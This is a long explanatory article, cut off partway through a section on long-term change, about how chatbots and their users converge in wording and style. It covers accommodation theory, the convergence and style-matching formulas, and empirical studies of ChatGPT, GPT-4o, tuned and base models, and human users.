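# How chatbots and their users come to talk and think alike

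## What is linguistic accommodation, and how is it measured?

Linguistic accommodation is the adjustment of one's language to a conversation partner. Someone who spends an afternoon with a fast talker may speed up, and a newcomer to an office may start saying "circle back" because colleagues do. Linguists and psychologists, who have studied accommodation between people since the 1970s, call it convergence when it makes two speakers more alike and divergence when it makes them less alike. Chatbots raise the questions of whether the program comes to write like its user or the user like the program, and whether opinions spread along with the wording.

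### Why people adjust to each other

The main framework is communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues began to develop in the early 1970s. Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, trace it to dissatisfaction with sociolinguistics, which described how speech varies between settings but did little to explain why. A woman from Glasgow who works in London converges if she softens her accent for a client who has trouble following her. If a colleague mocks the accent and she responds by exaggerating it, she diverges. Talking to everybody exactly as she talks at home is called maintenance.

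People can also adapt too much or too little. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, define overaccommodation as adjustment that the listener perceives as going beyond the desired level. For example, a nurse overaccommodates by speaking slowly and in baby talk to a mentally sharp eighty-year-old. A specialist who explains a diagnosis to the same patient in medical jargon underaccommodates. Both terms depend on what the listener wants. Over-convergence does not, because a speaker over-converges by matching a partner more closely than people match each other in comparable conversations, even if the partner likes it or never notices.

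According to the theory, people converge when they want a partner's approval and expect it to be worth the effort, because we tend to like those who resemble us. They diverge to distance themselves from the partner or the group the partner represents. Gallois and colleagues add the more practical motive of being understood, which can lead people to converge or diverge. We therefore can't infer a motive from the direction of an adjustment. For example, a therapist may deliberately talk less so that a patient will talk more, which is divergence in the amount of speech but isn't hostile.

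Speakers also don't reliably know whether they are converging or diverging. Gallois and colleagues describe a 1982 study of pairs with unequal status, in which the higher-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard while the lower-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. By objective measures the pairs were diverging, but the speakers thought they were converging because each was adjusting to a stereotype of how the other sort of person talks. Asking people whether they have adapted is therefore not a reliable way to measure accommodation. Wu and Cai (2026) point out in *A model of rational interlocutors* that beliefs about the partner matter in the same way when the partner is a computer.

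### Habit, priming and agreed names

People sometimes copy each other's wording even when they are unlikely to be seeking approval. In a Dutch experiment from 1982, researchers telephoned shopkeepers and asked either "What time do you close?" or "At what time do you close?" Shopkeepers who heard "at" were more likely to use it in their answer, as in "At five o'clock".

*Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (Pickering and Garrod, 2004) explains accommodation as an automatic process. Hearing a sentence activates mental representations of its words, grammar and meaning. Speaking draws on the same representations, and those already active are easier to use. Psychologists call this priming, and it takes no decision and almost no effort. In one of the experiments behind this account, people took turns describing pictures with a partner who was secretly following a script. When the partner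 said "the cowboy offering the robber the banana" rather than "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber", people tended to use the same construction for a different picture. The effect was stronger when their picture called for the same verb.

Pickering and Garrod argue that similarity at one level of language promotes similarity at the others, so that shared words lead to shared grammar and eventually to a shared picture of the situation under discussion. In one study, pairs of players described positions in a maze to each other. Some pairs came to describe positions by shape ("upside down T shape"), and others used paths and coordinates. The two players in each pair ended up using the same scheme, usually without ever discussing it.

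Critics replied at once, in the same journal issue. Brennan and Metzing (2004) objected that the account ignores how flexibly people adapt to particular partners. *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004) held that much of dialogue calls for processes that are less automatic than priming, though not fully deliberate either. ("Alignment" is Pickering and Garrod's word for convergence of mental representations; in AI research it means something else.)

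The best evidence for the critics comes from lexical entrainment, which is settling on the partner's word for a thing when other words were available. Speakers usually have plenty of alternatives. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that people in two separate conversations picked the same term for the same common object only about 10 percent of the time. Terms vary much less within one conversation. Brennan and the psychologist Herbert Clark studied how this happens by having pairs of people who could not see each other arrange identical sets of picture cards in the same order. At first each set held only one fish, one dog, one shoe and one car, so "the fish" was enough. The researchers then added more of each, so that people had to say something like "the rainbow fish", and afterward went back to the first set.

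People kept the longer name 46 to 52 percent of the time, even though the shorter "the fish" would now have been adequate and they had referred to other objects about eleven times in between. They kept it more often if they had used it through four rounds than through one, and were more likely to drop it when the experimenters gave them a new partner. Brennan and Clark say the first pair had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of the object in a certain way, which the shared name marks.

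Simple priming doesn't easily explain this result, because a word that is merely active in memory should stay active whoever is listening. Brennan acknowledges another possible explanation for the new-partner finding. New partners who needed only "fish" would interrupt with a "yeah" as soon as they had heard enough, which may have nudged the speaker toward the short form. That would still be an effect of the interaction between two people, beyond priming in the speaker's own memory.

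The automatic account does better with small grammatical words. In *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011) studied film scripts, where the person writing a reply gains nothing socially from pleasing the character who spoke before. Across some 220,000 exchanges from 617 films, characters still converged on all nine classes of grammatical words they examined. Convergence seems to be so much a part of how we expect dialogue to sound that writers reproduce it without a social motive. Twitter users, who were talking to real people, converged more than film characters on every class, so social motives may add to the habit, although tweets and screenplays differ in many other ways. The film result is relevant to chatbots because it shows that text can converge even when whatever produced it had no approval to gain.

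### Two formulas

Most measures of convergence count function words, which are short grammatical words such as articles, pronouns, prepositions and negations. They make up about 0.05 percent of English vocabulary but more than half of the words people use, according to *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais, 2011). People choose them with little attention, and they depend much less on the topic than nouns do.

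The convergence score, which that Twitter study introduced, asks whether one person's use of a feature triggers it in the other's very next reply. For a feature t, such as "contains at least one negation", the score of speaker B toward speaker A is:

P(B uses t, given that A just used t) − P(B uses t)

In an example with invented numbers, Ana sends Ben 100 messages and he replies to each one. Fifty of her messages contain a negation. Ben uses a negation in 26 of his replies to those messages and in 14 of his replies to the other fifty. His rate is therefore 26/50, or 0.52, after a message with a negation, and 40/100, or 0.40, overall. His score toward Ana is the difference, +0.12.

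Ana's score is calculated the same way. She writes 100 replies to Ben, and 50 of them contain a negation. Forty of Ben's messages contained a negation, and Ana used one in 20 of her replies to those messages. Her score is therefore 0.50 − 0.50, or zero, so Ben moves toward Ana but she does not move toward him. A negative score would have meant divergence. Different words count as a match if they belong to the same category. In an exchange from the film *The Getaway* that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee quote, one character says "at least" and the other replies with "much", which match because both are quantifiers.

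The score has a quirk that matters a great deal once one of the speakers is a machine. A little algebra turns the formula into a product:

P(A does not use t) × [P(B uses t after A did) − P(B uses t after A did not)]

In the example this is 0.5 × (0.52 − 0.28), which is again 0.12. If Ana instead used negations in 95 messages out of 100, and Ben reacted to their presence or absence exactly as before, the score would fall to 0.05 × 0.24, or 0.012, a tenth of its earlier value. The same problem can arise with chatbots, because they often write long messages, and nearly every long message contains nearly every class of function word. Message length can also inflate the score. If long messages tend to draw long replies, articles will tend to appear together in both, and the formula will record convergence on articles when the speakers have only matched each other's length.

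The other standard measure is the style-matching score, which Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010), in *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*, introduced in a study of 324 people working in 70 groups. It compares overall rates. If a and b are the percentages of two people's words that belong to some class, the score for that class is:

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

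Identical rates give a score of 1, and the score falls toward 0 as the rates move apart. Researchers then average the scores across word classes. In an invented example, articles make up 9 percent of Ana's words and 3 percent of Ben's, so their score is 1 − 6/12, or 0.5. A month later it is 0.8. Ben could have risen to 6 percent while Ana stayed at 9 (1 − 3/15), or Ana could have dropped to 4.5 percent while Ben stayed at 3 (1 − 1.5/7.5). The score doesn't show which of them changed, because swapping a and b gives the same result.

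Only the convergence score shows who moved toward whom, but it measures just the reaction from one message to the next. It would miss a user who slowly picked up a chatbot's habits over a year without reacting to any single message. Detecting that change requires tracking each speaker's own rates over time.

### Alike compared with what?

Every measure of accommodation needs a baseline that shows how similar the speakers' language would have been without adapting. Two people discussing risotto will both say "rice", "stock" and "stir", but they would have said these words to anyone, so a raw count of shared vocabulary would overstate how much they had converged.

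The simplest baseline is chance. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues compute how often both messages in a real exchange show a feature, and subtract how often two unrelated messages both show it. Suppose both messages contain a hedge such as "maybe" in 20 percent of real exchanges and in 12 percent of random pairings. The excess is then 8 percentage points. They do not call this excess accommodation, since friends talk to each other partly because they are already similar, and they would write alike even if neither adjusted. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* raises the same concern about the style-matching score, which may reflect similarity that existed before the conversation.

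The convergence score controls for prior resemblance by subtracting B's usual rate in replies to A, so a stable likeness between the two drops out. Topic is harder to control for. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee tested its effect by comparing a message with the partner's second reply instead of the first, since the second is probably still on the same subject. Convergence fell for every class of words, sometimes steeply, which subject matter alone cannot explain.

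Another method is the mismatched pair. The researcher compares Ana's half of a cooking conversation with the half of a stranger who was talking about cooking to somebody else. If Ana's language is more similar to Ben's than to the stranger's, the extra similarity may be real adaptation. The stranger's conversation has to be about cooking too, because otherwise the result would include the whole effect of the topic. Choices like these can change the findings. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied the convergence score to logs of ChatGPT conversations and suggests that the results may differ from another team's because that team compared users' real partners with random conversations. Any claim that a chatbot over-converges also requires a baseline of people talking to people, preferably about similar things and at similar length.

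### Where a chatbot gets its words

The program behind a chatbot is a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. In instruction tuning, developers train it on examples of requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have added more questions. Next, people compare alternative replies, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Many recent models also train on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics and coding.

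The finished chatbot's model computes each reply one piece at a time from its context, which is text consisting of the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and sometimes notes saved from earlier chats. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout.

Convergence could enter at several of these points. It is common in human dialogue, so a model trained to predict dialogue should learn that replies tend to echo what came before. Ratings could strengthen the tendency, because people generally like a partner who converges, as long as the convergence is not excessive and seems well meant. The user's own words are also part of the context from which the model computes every reply. How much each stage contributes is an open question, and Blevins, for example, does not try to separate them.

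### What it means to "become alike"

People's wording can converge without their opinions converging. Pickering and Garrod give the example of two people arguing over whether the Conservatives or Labour should govern Britain. To disagree at all, they must use the parties' names for the same things and share a rough idea of what each party stands for. Their language may converge a good deal while neither changes their mind. That would be linguistic convergence without attitudinal convergence, which is movement in opinions or values. The reverse also happens, when someone is persuaded but keeps talking as before. The distinction is harder to draw when names aren't neutral. Someone who adopts "the rainbow fish" has accepted a way of looking at a fish, and someone who adopts "death tax" for a tax on inheritance has accepted a more loaded view.

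A change in language can be temporary or lasting. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues treat accommodation from one turn to the next as separate from long-term accommodation. They found little evidence of the long-term kind, mostly because studying it requires records of the same people over a long period. The distinction is fairly sharp in a chatbot, which loses what it picked up from the context once that context is gone, unless saved notes bring it back or the developer later trains on the conversation. It is less clear in people, since a word that priming made easier to say may fade within a day or become a habit.

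Finally, a change in a population's language does not show how individuals' language changed. If a word doubles in frequency across a million published articles, many authors may be using it slightly more, or a few may be using it constantly. Or no author's vocabulary may have changed, and some may be pasting in text from a chatbot. Conversely, millions of users might each converge toward their chatbot's language during a conversation but write no differently elsewhere.

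## How closely do chatbots mirror their users' language?

Chatbots match their users' wording more than users match the chatbots'. The broadest evidence from real conversations comes from Blevins, who used WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations of two to ten exchanges in each of eight languages and calculated the convergence score in both directions. ChatGPT's average was higher than its users' in every language. The size of the difference depends a good deal on the measure, and so does whether ChatGPT matches its users more closely than people match each other.

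### What the ChatGPT logs show

Blevins scored nine classes of function words and, separately, the hundred most frequent nouns that have at least one synonym. Someone who says "error" could have said "mistake", so repeating a partner's "error" may be lexical entrainment. For comparison, Blevins scored two English collections of people talking to people. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations that learners of English wrote, and the Ubuntu corpus comes from a chat room where people help each other with a computer operating system. The English scores were:

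| Who is replying | Function words (average) | Negations | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to users | .068 | .213 | .442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | .035 | .081 | .141 |
| People in DailyDialog | .036 | −.005 | .132 |
| People asking for help in Ubuntu | .022 | .012 | .104 |
| People giving help in Ubuntu | .020 | .011 | .103 |

ChatGPT's score of .068 means that when a user's message contained a class of function word, ChatGPT's reply was on average 6.8 percentage points more likely than usual to contain that class too. Its users scored about half that, which is close to what people score with each other. Blevins concludes that people accommodate a chatbot much as they would a person, while ChatGPT over-converges.

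The conclusion about ChatGPT has some limits. The logs come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. The human conversations are all in English, so in the other seven languages we can compare ChatGPT only with its own users. Even in English, people in DailyDialog scored higher than ChatGPT on four of the nine classes (articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers). The average also depends heavily on negations. Without them, ChatGPT's score drops to .050 and DailyDialog's rises to .041, while the Ubuntu scores stay near .02.

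Negations may stand out partly because the formula holds down the scores of very common features. Nearly every long reply contains a preposition, which keeps the preposition score down, but many contain no negation.

### Could topic and length explain the gap?

The twofold gap between ChatGPT and its users also needs careful interpretation, because the formula can produce such a gap even when neither side has adapted to the other. In an invented example, half of all conversations are about broken software and half are about cooking. In the software conversations, 40 percent of the users' messages and 80 percent of ChatGPT's contain a negation. In the cooking conversations, the figures are 10 and 40 percent. Within each kind of conversation, neither side adjusts its use of negation to the other's.

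In this example, ChatGPT uses a negation in 60 percent of its replies overall and in 72 percent of its replies to messages that contain one, because most such messages come from people with broken software. Its score is the difference, +0.12. Users use a negation in 25 percent of their messages overall and in 30 percent of those that follow a negation from ChatGPT, so their score is only +0.05. For the same degree of association, the formula gives a higher score to whoever is replying to the partner who uses the feature less often. That will usually be the chatbot, because its messages are longer and so more likely to contain any given feature.

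Blevins averages over all the turns in a sample and doesn't control for topic, so some of the measured convergence may come from the user and chatbot discussing the same thing. This is especially likely for nouns. Someone who asks how to rename a file will get an answer containing the word "file", and a good deal of the .442 score must come from chatbots simply answering the question.

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, used a measure that treats the two sides more evenly. They took 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, a later model, each at least five exchanges long. The median user message had 18 words and the median reply 271. They described each message by how often it used ten classes of function words and calculated how similar that profile was to the partner's preceding message. They then subtracted its similarity to a random partner message from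 some other conversation. A shared topic makes a reply resemble the question, but it should make the next question resemble the reply about as much, so topic alone wouldn't favor either side. GPT-4o's result was still .068 and its users' .037. (The scales differ, so it is a coincidence that .068 appears in both studies.)

Editing requests could still inflate the chatbot's side, because a chatbot correcting a pasted essay will repeat most of it, while users have less reason to repeat the chatbot's text. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) avoids both this problem and the difference in length. It analyzes 87 stories that people wrote in alternating turns with one of four newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both sides averaged fewer than thirty words a turn. The emotional tone of a model's turn correlated with that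 of the person's preceding turn at .232, compared with .091 in the other direction. The study measured tone rather than grammar, but the influence was again stronger from person to model.

I would therefore trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

### Do users come closer as a conversation goes on?

Blevins also found no consistent rise in the scores over the course of a conversation. Of the 32 trend lines fitted, one for each combination of language, speaker (ChatGPT or user) and type of word, ten had a significant slope, some upward and some downward. For example, ChatGPT and its users both matched each other's function words more as conversations went on in Russian, but less in Portuguese.

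Chen and colleagues found that similarity rose during conversations, but only on the users' side. GPT-4o adapted at once. Its first reply was .171 more similar to the user's message than to a random user's, and the figure then settled at about .068. Users started lower and gained about .004 per turn, entirely through pronouns in the "I" and "you" groups. GPT-4o writes "I" rarely and "you" moderately often, and users drifted toward that pattern.

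The drift is small, at 0.14 standard deviations for "I" and 0.22 for "you" over nine turns, and similarity rose in only about half of the conversations. It was strongest in a mixed group that included brainstorming, role-play and casual chat, and absent in conversations about coding. People also say "I" less as a phone call with another person goes on, and Chen and colleagues think this habit contributes to the result. But a user who only says "I" less should also grow more similar to GPT-4o's replies to everyone else, and they subtract that similarity, so it's hard to say how much of the drift the habit explains.

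Both studies can be right, because one measures how strongly users react to each message and the other measures how close their language is to the chatbot's. Suppose that early in a conversation a user writes "you" in 30 percent of replies to messages without the word and in 36 percent of replies to messages with it. Near the end the figures are 40 and 46 percent. The user's reaction to each message is still 6 points, so the convergence score stays flat if the chatbot's own habits don't change. Yet the user now writes "you" ten points more often and is closer to a chatbot that uses the word a lot. Blevins makes the general point that steady coordination can add up to growing similarity. The studies also group words differently. Blevins puts all personal pronouns together, so a shift from "I" to "you" could cancel out.

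Similarity in wording can also fall over a conversation. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 analysis of 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that meaning converged in about 77 percent of them and wording diverged in about 57 percent. A user and a chatbot may settle on what they are talking about while one keeps writing fragments and the other paragraphs.

### The same line from a person and from a model

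When researchers compare ChatGPT logs with conversations between people, they can't be sure that a person in ChatGPT's place would have matched the user any less. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, avoided this problem by having models continue existing dialogues from DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews. A model saw at least the first five turns of a dialogue and then wrote the rest of one speaker's part. The researchers compared each line it wrote with the original human line and with a random line from another dialogue.

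The researchers tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, each in a base version, which has only been pretrained, and an instruction-tuned version.

The models over-matched most clearly by reusing words. In 79 percent of the 48 combinations of model and dialogue collection, the model's lines repeated significantly more of the preceding line than the human originals did. In the DailyDialog collection, about 24 percent of the words in a human line also appeared in the line before it, compared with 31 to 34 percent for base models and 24 to 30 percent for tuned ones. Models also matched the length of the preceding line more closely than people did in 62.5 percent of the combinations.

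The results for function words were more mixed. In DailyDialog, base models matched the previous speaker's use of quantifiers, conjunctions and adverbs, among others, more closely than people did, but some of this came from the scoring, which counts two lines without a quantifier as a match. Most lines contain no quantifiers, and base models use them less than people do whatever the previous speaker has said, so their replies often match. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten." The human reply asks whether to add "some" baby's breath, while the base model's reply is "Do you want them delivered?" The model's reply counts as the better match because, like the customer's line, it has no quantifier.

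Tuned models match the other speaker's language less than base models do. After a pharmacist's line without a conjunction, a base Gemma model wrote "Thank you." The tuned version wrote "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?", and the "and" lowered its matching score. Tuned models use conjunctions more often than people or base models do. Blevins and colleagues suggest that base models match more because pretraining fits them closely to the text they are given, while tuning encourages them to add new information. The frequent conjunctions suggest that tuning also gives a model its own style, and a model with a settled style will match others less.

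Names are the exception. In DailyDialog, the preceding line contained 1.5 percent of the proper nouns in human replies, 1.4 to 2.2 percent of those in base models' replies, and 3.7 to 6.7 percent of those in tuned models' replies. Tuned models also repeated more names than base models in the film scripts and interviews, but in the interviews they didn't clearly exceed people, who repeated just over a quarter of their names from the line before. Tuned models probably repeat more names than base models because tuning rewards answers that address the request. A useful reply to a question about Lisbon will usually say "Lisbon", even if the rest is in the model's standard style.

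For tuned models, the kind people chat with, this experiment gives weaker evidence of over-convergence than the ChatGPT logs do. Tuned Llama models matched function words in DailyDialog about as closely as people did, and several tuned Gemma models matched some classes of function words less closely than people did. However, finishing a film script is an odd task for a chatbot, and it may behave differently when a user asks it for help.

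### What tuning removes

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten series of open models through each stage of tuning. They wrote the same requests in different styles, such as British and American spelling, and scored how much the replies differed, ignoring any wording copied from the request. A score of 1 would mean that the replies differed as much as the requests did, and a score of 0 would mean that the style of the request made no difference.

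In one model, OLMo-2-7B, the score for matching British spelling was .171 after pretraining. It fell to .120 after instruction tuning and to .058 after preference training, which uses comparisons between replies. Preference training reduced matching of informal style in all ten model series. OLMo-2-7B still matched formal style, with a score of .141. Five chatbots in public use scored at most .053 for informal style and even lower for most of the dialect grammar tested.

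Chatbots usually don't copy a user's casual style, which limits the claim that they over-mirror their users. A person who types "hey can u fix this" will usually get a reply in standard prose, though it may well repeat the person's nouns. Polished replies probably win most comparisons during preference training, so a model learns to write them however the user writes.

### Shared words without a shared agreement

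Two language models that talk to each other converge as well. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B repeated grammatical structures more within a conversation than across conversations, and that they kept adapting throughout. When Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter had models write phone conversations, the two imaginary callers matched each other more than real callers do, according to Neuroscience News' *Why AI Conversations Still Sound Fake*.

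Besides repeating each other's words, people form conceptual pacts, which are agreements about what to call something. In Brennan and Clark's card-matching experiments, partners settled on names such as "the rainbow fish" and were more likely to drop them with a new partner. If models adapt to users in this way, the terms they share with a user should depend on whom they have been talking to.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 pairs of GPT-5 models and recordings of 42 human pairs. One partner described an abstract shape made of geometric pieces, and the other had to find it among twenty on a board. The same shapes came up repeatedly. The researchers also built artificial pairs by combining rounds from two real pairs describing the same shape at about the same stage of the game. Both members of an artificial pair had practice with the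 shape but had never talked to each other.

Among people, about one turn in five contained vocabulary that the pair shared. Such turns were rare in artificial pairs, whose members had not exchanged messages. Among the models, the share was 97.9% for real pairs and 98.2% for artificial ones, so two copies of GPT-5 used the same words whether or not they had talked to each other.

That comparison is not decisive, because the models wrote about 59 words a turn and the people about 7. Nearly every turn that long will contain a shared word, so real pairs can hardly score higher. The length of the descriptions is better evidence. By the last part of a session, people used only about 30 percent as many content words as at the start, since "the batman" was now enough. The models stayed at about 90 percent and kept writing phrases like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle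 with a notch".

GPT-5 might form short names if it had a reason to. The game didn't penalize long descriptions, and the models' sessions were shorter, so each shape came up less often. But the people weren't told to be brief either, and they still shortened their descriptions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models coordinated without forming pacts. Their experiment didn't pair models with people, so it doesn't show how a model responds when a human partner starts saying "the batman".

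### How prediction produces mirroring

Mirroring needs no social motive, because it follows from the way language models learn and write. Suppose a user writes, "My lorry won't start."

Chatbots' tendency to mirror their users begins in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word. If "lorry" appears once on a page, it will probably appear again, and "tyre" and "petrol" are also more likely to appear there than on most pages. When the model gives the actual next word too low a probability, training adjusts the weights to raise it. Weights that use earlier words as evidence about later ones make better predictions, so training strengthens them. The same goes for style, since a page of short, blunt sentences will probably continue with more of them.

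In a conversation, the model predicts each word of its reply from the text so far, including the user's message. Suppose the user has mentioned a "lorry". When the reply has to name the vehicle, the model computes a probability for every word it could use. To use invented figures, "lorry" might get 75 percent and "truck" 10 percent. If the user had written "vehicle" instead, "lorry" might get 5 percent and "truck" 60 percent. The program picks a word according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. If it picks "lorry", later predictions are based on two instances of the word. Grammatical words affect predictions in the same way, but each one shifts the probabilities much less.

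This would also explain why models can match a partner more closely than people do. Blevins and colleagues point out that models learn from complete documents, often by a single author, and authors are consistent with themselves. A model that carries this regularity into a dialogue may treat the other speaker's words as its own. It doesn't do so entirely, since in the dialogue experiment the models' lines usually resembled earlier lines from their own part more than the other speaker's, as human lines do.

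Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, measured how strongly an earlier word affects a later choice. They gave 15 models sentences to complete, such as "Greg looked down and realized he was missing his ___", which people complete with "ring" about 15 percent of the time. The same word also fitted several later sentences, which were separated by unrelated ones. By the word's fourth appearance, base models gave it a probability roughly 8 to 60 times higher than at first, however many sentences came in between. In tuned models the probability was about 2 to 6 times higher, and the effect faded with distance.

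Ren and Wang also looked for the part of the model responsible. Language models contain components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier text to the word being predicted. In a related task, models classified repeated words as living or nonliving. Ren and Wang switched off the ten heads whose attention to a word's earlier occurrences best predicted the benefit of repetition. In the base version of Llama 3, this reduced the benefit from 6.89 to 2.62 on their scale, while switching off random heads reduced it to 6.12.

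This is good evidence that looking back causes the effect in base models, though much of the benefit in that task came from having the earlier answer along with the earlier word. In the tuned version of Llama 3, the benefit was only 2.05, and switching off the heads barely changed it. It is therefore less clear how tuned models come to repeat their users. The models were also small, and sorting words is very different from conversation.

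Tuning and looking back at earlier text may together explain why GPT-4o adapted at once and then leveled off. When it writes its first reply, the conversation contains only the user's message. After that, its own long replies make up most of the text, so it can continue its own style as well as the user's.

### Is this accommodation in the human sense?

Chatbots adjust their language to their partner, so they show "accommodation" in the strict sense of the word. Communication accommodation theory also holds that people converge to win approval, but nothing in the process above involves wanting approval. Preference training could still have encouraged convergence if raters favored it. However, in most of the models that Kou and colleagues followed, this training reduced the matching of spelling and informal style, so it is unlikely to be the main source of this kind of mirroring. Sycophancy,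 a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, may have a different origin.

The closest human parallel is priming. In a version of the sentence task, 38 people produced the target word 11 percent of the time without having seen it and 28 percent of the time after seeing it once. The effect faded with distance in people but not in base models. In the classification task, repetition always helped another group of people but made two of the tuned models do worse. So when a chatbot picks up its user's word, this looks like human priming but probably works differently. The one experiment that tested for an agreement with a particular partner found no sign of one.

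## How does talking to a chatbot change a person's own language?

People write to chatbots somewhat more bluntly than they write to other people, and within a few conversations they usually settle on a small set of ways to ask for things. They also pick up a chatbot's words. In a large experiment, people whose chatbot had called something a "mug" mostly kept using that word minutes later when they described new pictures for someone else. It is much less clear whether such changes last.

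### How people write to a chatbot

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared messages people sent to human service agents with messages people sent to chatbots. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness, 5.3 percent higher for grammar and 1.4 percent higher for variety of vocabulary. The ratings for informativeness, clarity and strength of emotion did not differ reliably.

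These differences are modest. If messages to chatbots averaged 2 out of 5 for politeness, messages to people would average about 2.3. Zhang and Yu illustrate an extremely terse style with "paris next month. flights hotels?", which a model wrote when told to strip out grammar and courtesy. The average customer's writing is much closer to ordinary prose.

People who write to a chatbot may also differ from people who write to a human agent. Someone with a complicated complaint may wait for a human and explain the problem more carefully. Zhang and Yu describe an earlier study that comes closer to isolating the effect of the partner. The service in that study used both human and automated replies, and either disclosed or concealed the human involvement. People who knew about it wrote longer messages with more complex sentences, mainly because they cared about the impression they were making.

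Customers wrote the messages in Zhang and Yu's study to explain what they needed, usually in their first turn. The chatbot had written little or nothing for them to copy, so their bluntness probably reflects what they expect of chatbots in general. Chatbots tend to write polite, grammatical prose, so a customer who types "refund not arrived" is either diverging from the chatbot's style or ignoring it, and certainly not converging with it.

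### Do people match a computer more than a person?

Experiments from before chatbots could write fluently suggested that people match a partner's wording more when they believe the partner is a computer. In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) ran five experiments in which people took turns with a partner, naming pictures and picking out the ones the partner named. The researchers told participants that the partner was either a person or a computer, but every reply followed a script. Participants tended to repeat the partner's name for a picture in both cases, but they did so more with the supposed computer, and more when the researchers presented that computer as less capable rather than more capable.

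Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010) explain in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* that the usual explanations for convergence make different predictions about whether people match a computer's wording more than a person's. If people converge through priming, reading "couch" makes the word easier to use whoever wrote it, so they should match both equally. If they converge to be liked, they should match a computer no more than a person, because they have no stronger reason to please a computer. If they converge to be understood, they should match a computer more, because it may know "couch" but not "sofa". People do match computers more, which suggests that they want to be understood, on top of any priming.

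People also revise their beliefs about a computer as they talk to it. In a study described in the 2010 review, people slowed their speech for a slow-talking animated character, but they slowed down less when it seemed to understand them easily.

Not every experiment has found extra matching. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes spoken tasks in which people matched the grammar and word choice of human and computer partners equally. People judged a robotic voice to be less competent than a more human-sounding one, yet they didn't match it more. Priming alone can account for this result. A robotic voice may also be a weaker sign of incompetence than an explicit statement that the program is basic.

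Wu and Cai turn the wish to be understood into a formula. In simplified form, a speaker chooses the word with the highest value of:

ln P(the partner understands the word) − effort of using the word

Suppose that Ana normally says "cup" and her partner has just said "mug". With invented numbers, saying "cup" takes her 0.1 units of effort and saying "mug" takes 0.3, because it isn't her usual word. Each word's score is the natural logarithm of its chance of being understood, minus the effort. A capable partner has a 99 percent chance of understanding either word, so "cup" scores −0.11, "mug" scores −0.31, and she says "cup". A basic program has a 95 percent chance of understanding its own word, "mug", but only a 60 percent chance of understanding "cup". "Mug" then scores −0.35 and "cup" scores −0.61, so she switches to the program's word.

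If this is right, the extra matching comes from low expectations of the partner and should shrink as people come to see chatbots as competent. To support the first claim, Wu and Cai cite experiments without chatbots that Zhang and Cai published in 2026. When a partner in a picture game called a doctor "the white coat", participants became more likely to describe other people by their appearance, for example saying a lawyer was "wearing a tie". They picked up this habit more from a child than from an adult, and more from a non-native speaker than from a native one. So a partner's apparent competence can affect convergence even when the partner is human.

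The evidence about capable chatbots is weaker. Wu and Cai cite Blevins's finding that users match ChatGPT about as much as people match each other, and a 2025 experiment by Li in which people repeated a partner's grammatical structures less when they believed the same partner was artificial. Both results fit the prediction, but neither tests it directly. Blevins compared conversations from very different settings, and Li measured grammar, while the older experiments measured names for things. A better test would repeat the picture-naming game with identical replies, telling some participants that the replies came from a current chatbot and others that they came from a primitive program.

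The extra matching has therefore probably become weaker with current chatbots, but convergence is unlikely to disappear, because priming doesn't depend on believing that the partner has trouble understanding.

People writing in a second language may respond to a chatbot differently than native speakers do. Wu and Cai cite two studies of typed dialogue in which language learners matched native speakers more than they matched other non-native speakers. Learners have a reason to copy a partner who knows the language better than they do. If they see a chatbot as such a partner, its fluency could make them match it more, even though that fluency gives native speakers one less reason to adapt.

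### How much do users change over months?

A person who matches a chatbot's language in one conversation may not carry the change into the next. Two studies from 2026 therefore followed users across many conversations, and both found that users' habits changed little.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analyzed six months of conversations from 2024 between about 12,000 users and Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. They excluded anyone who had used it in the preceding three months, so most of those remaining were probably new to it. They measured complexity by the length of users' sentences. Across Copilot's users as a whole, sentence length rose by about half over the six months, but individual users' sentences grew by only 6 to 10 percent between the first and last quarters of their active days.

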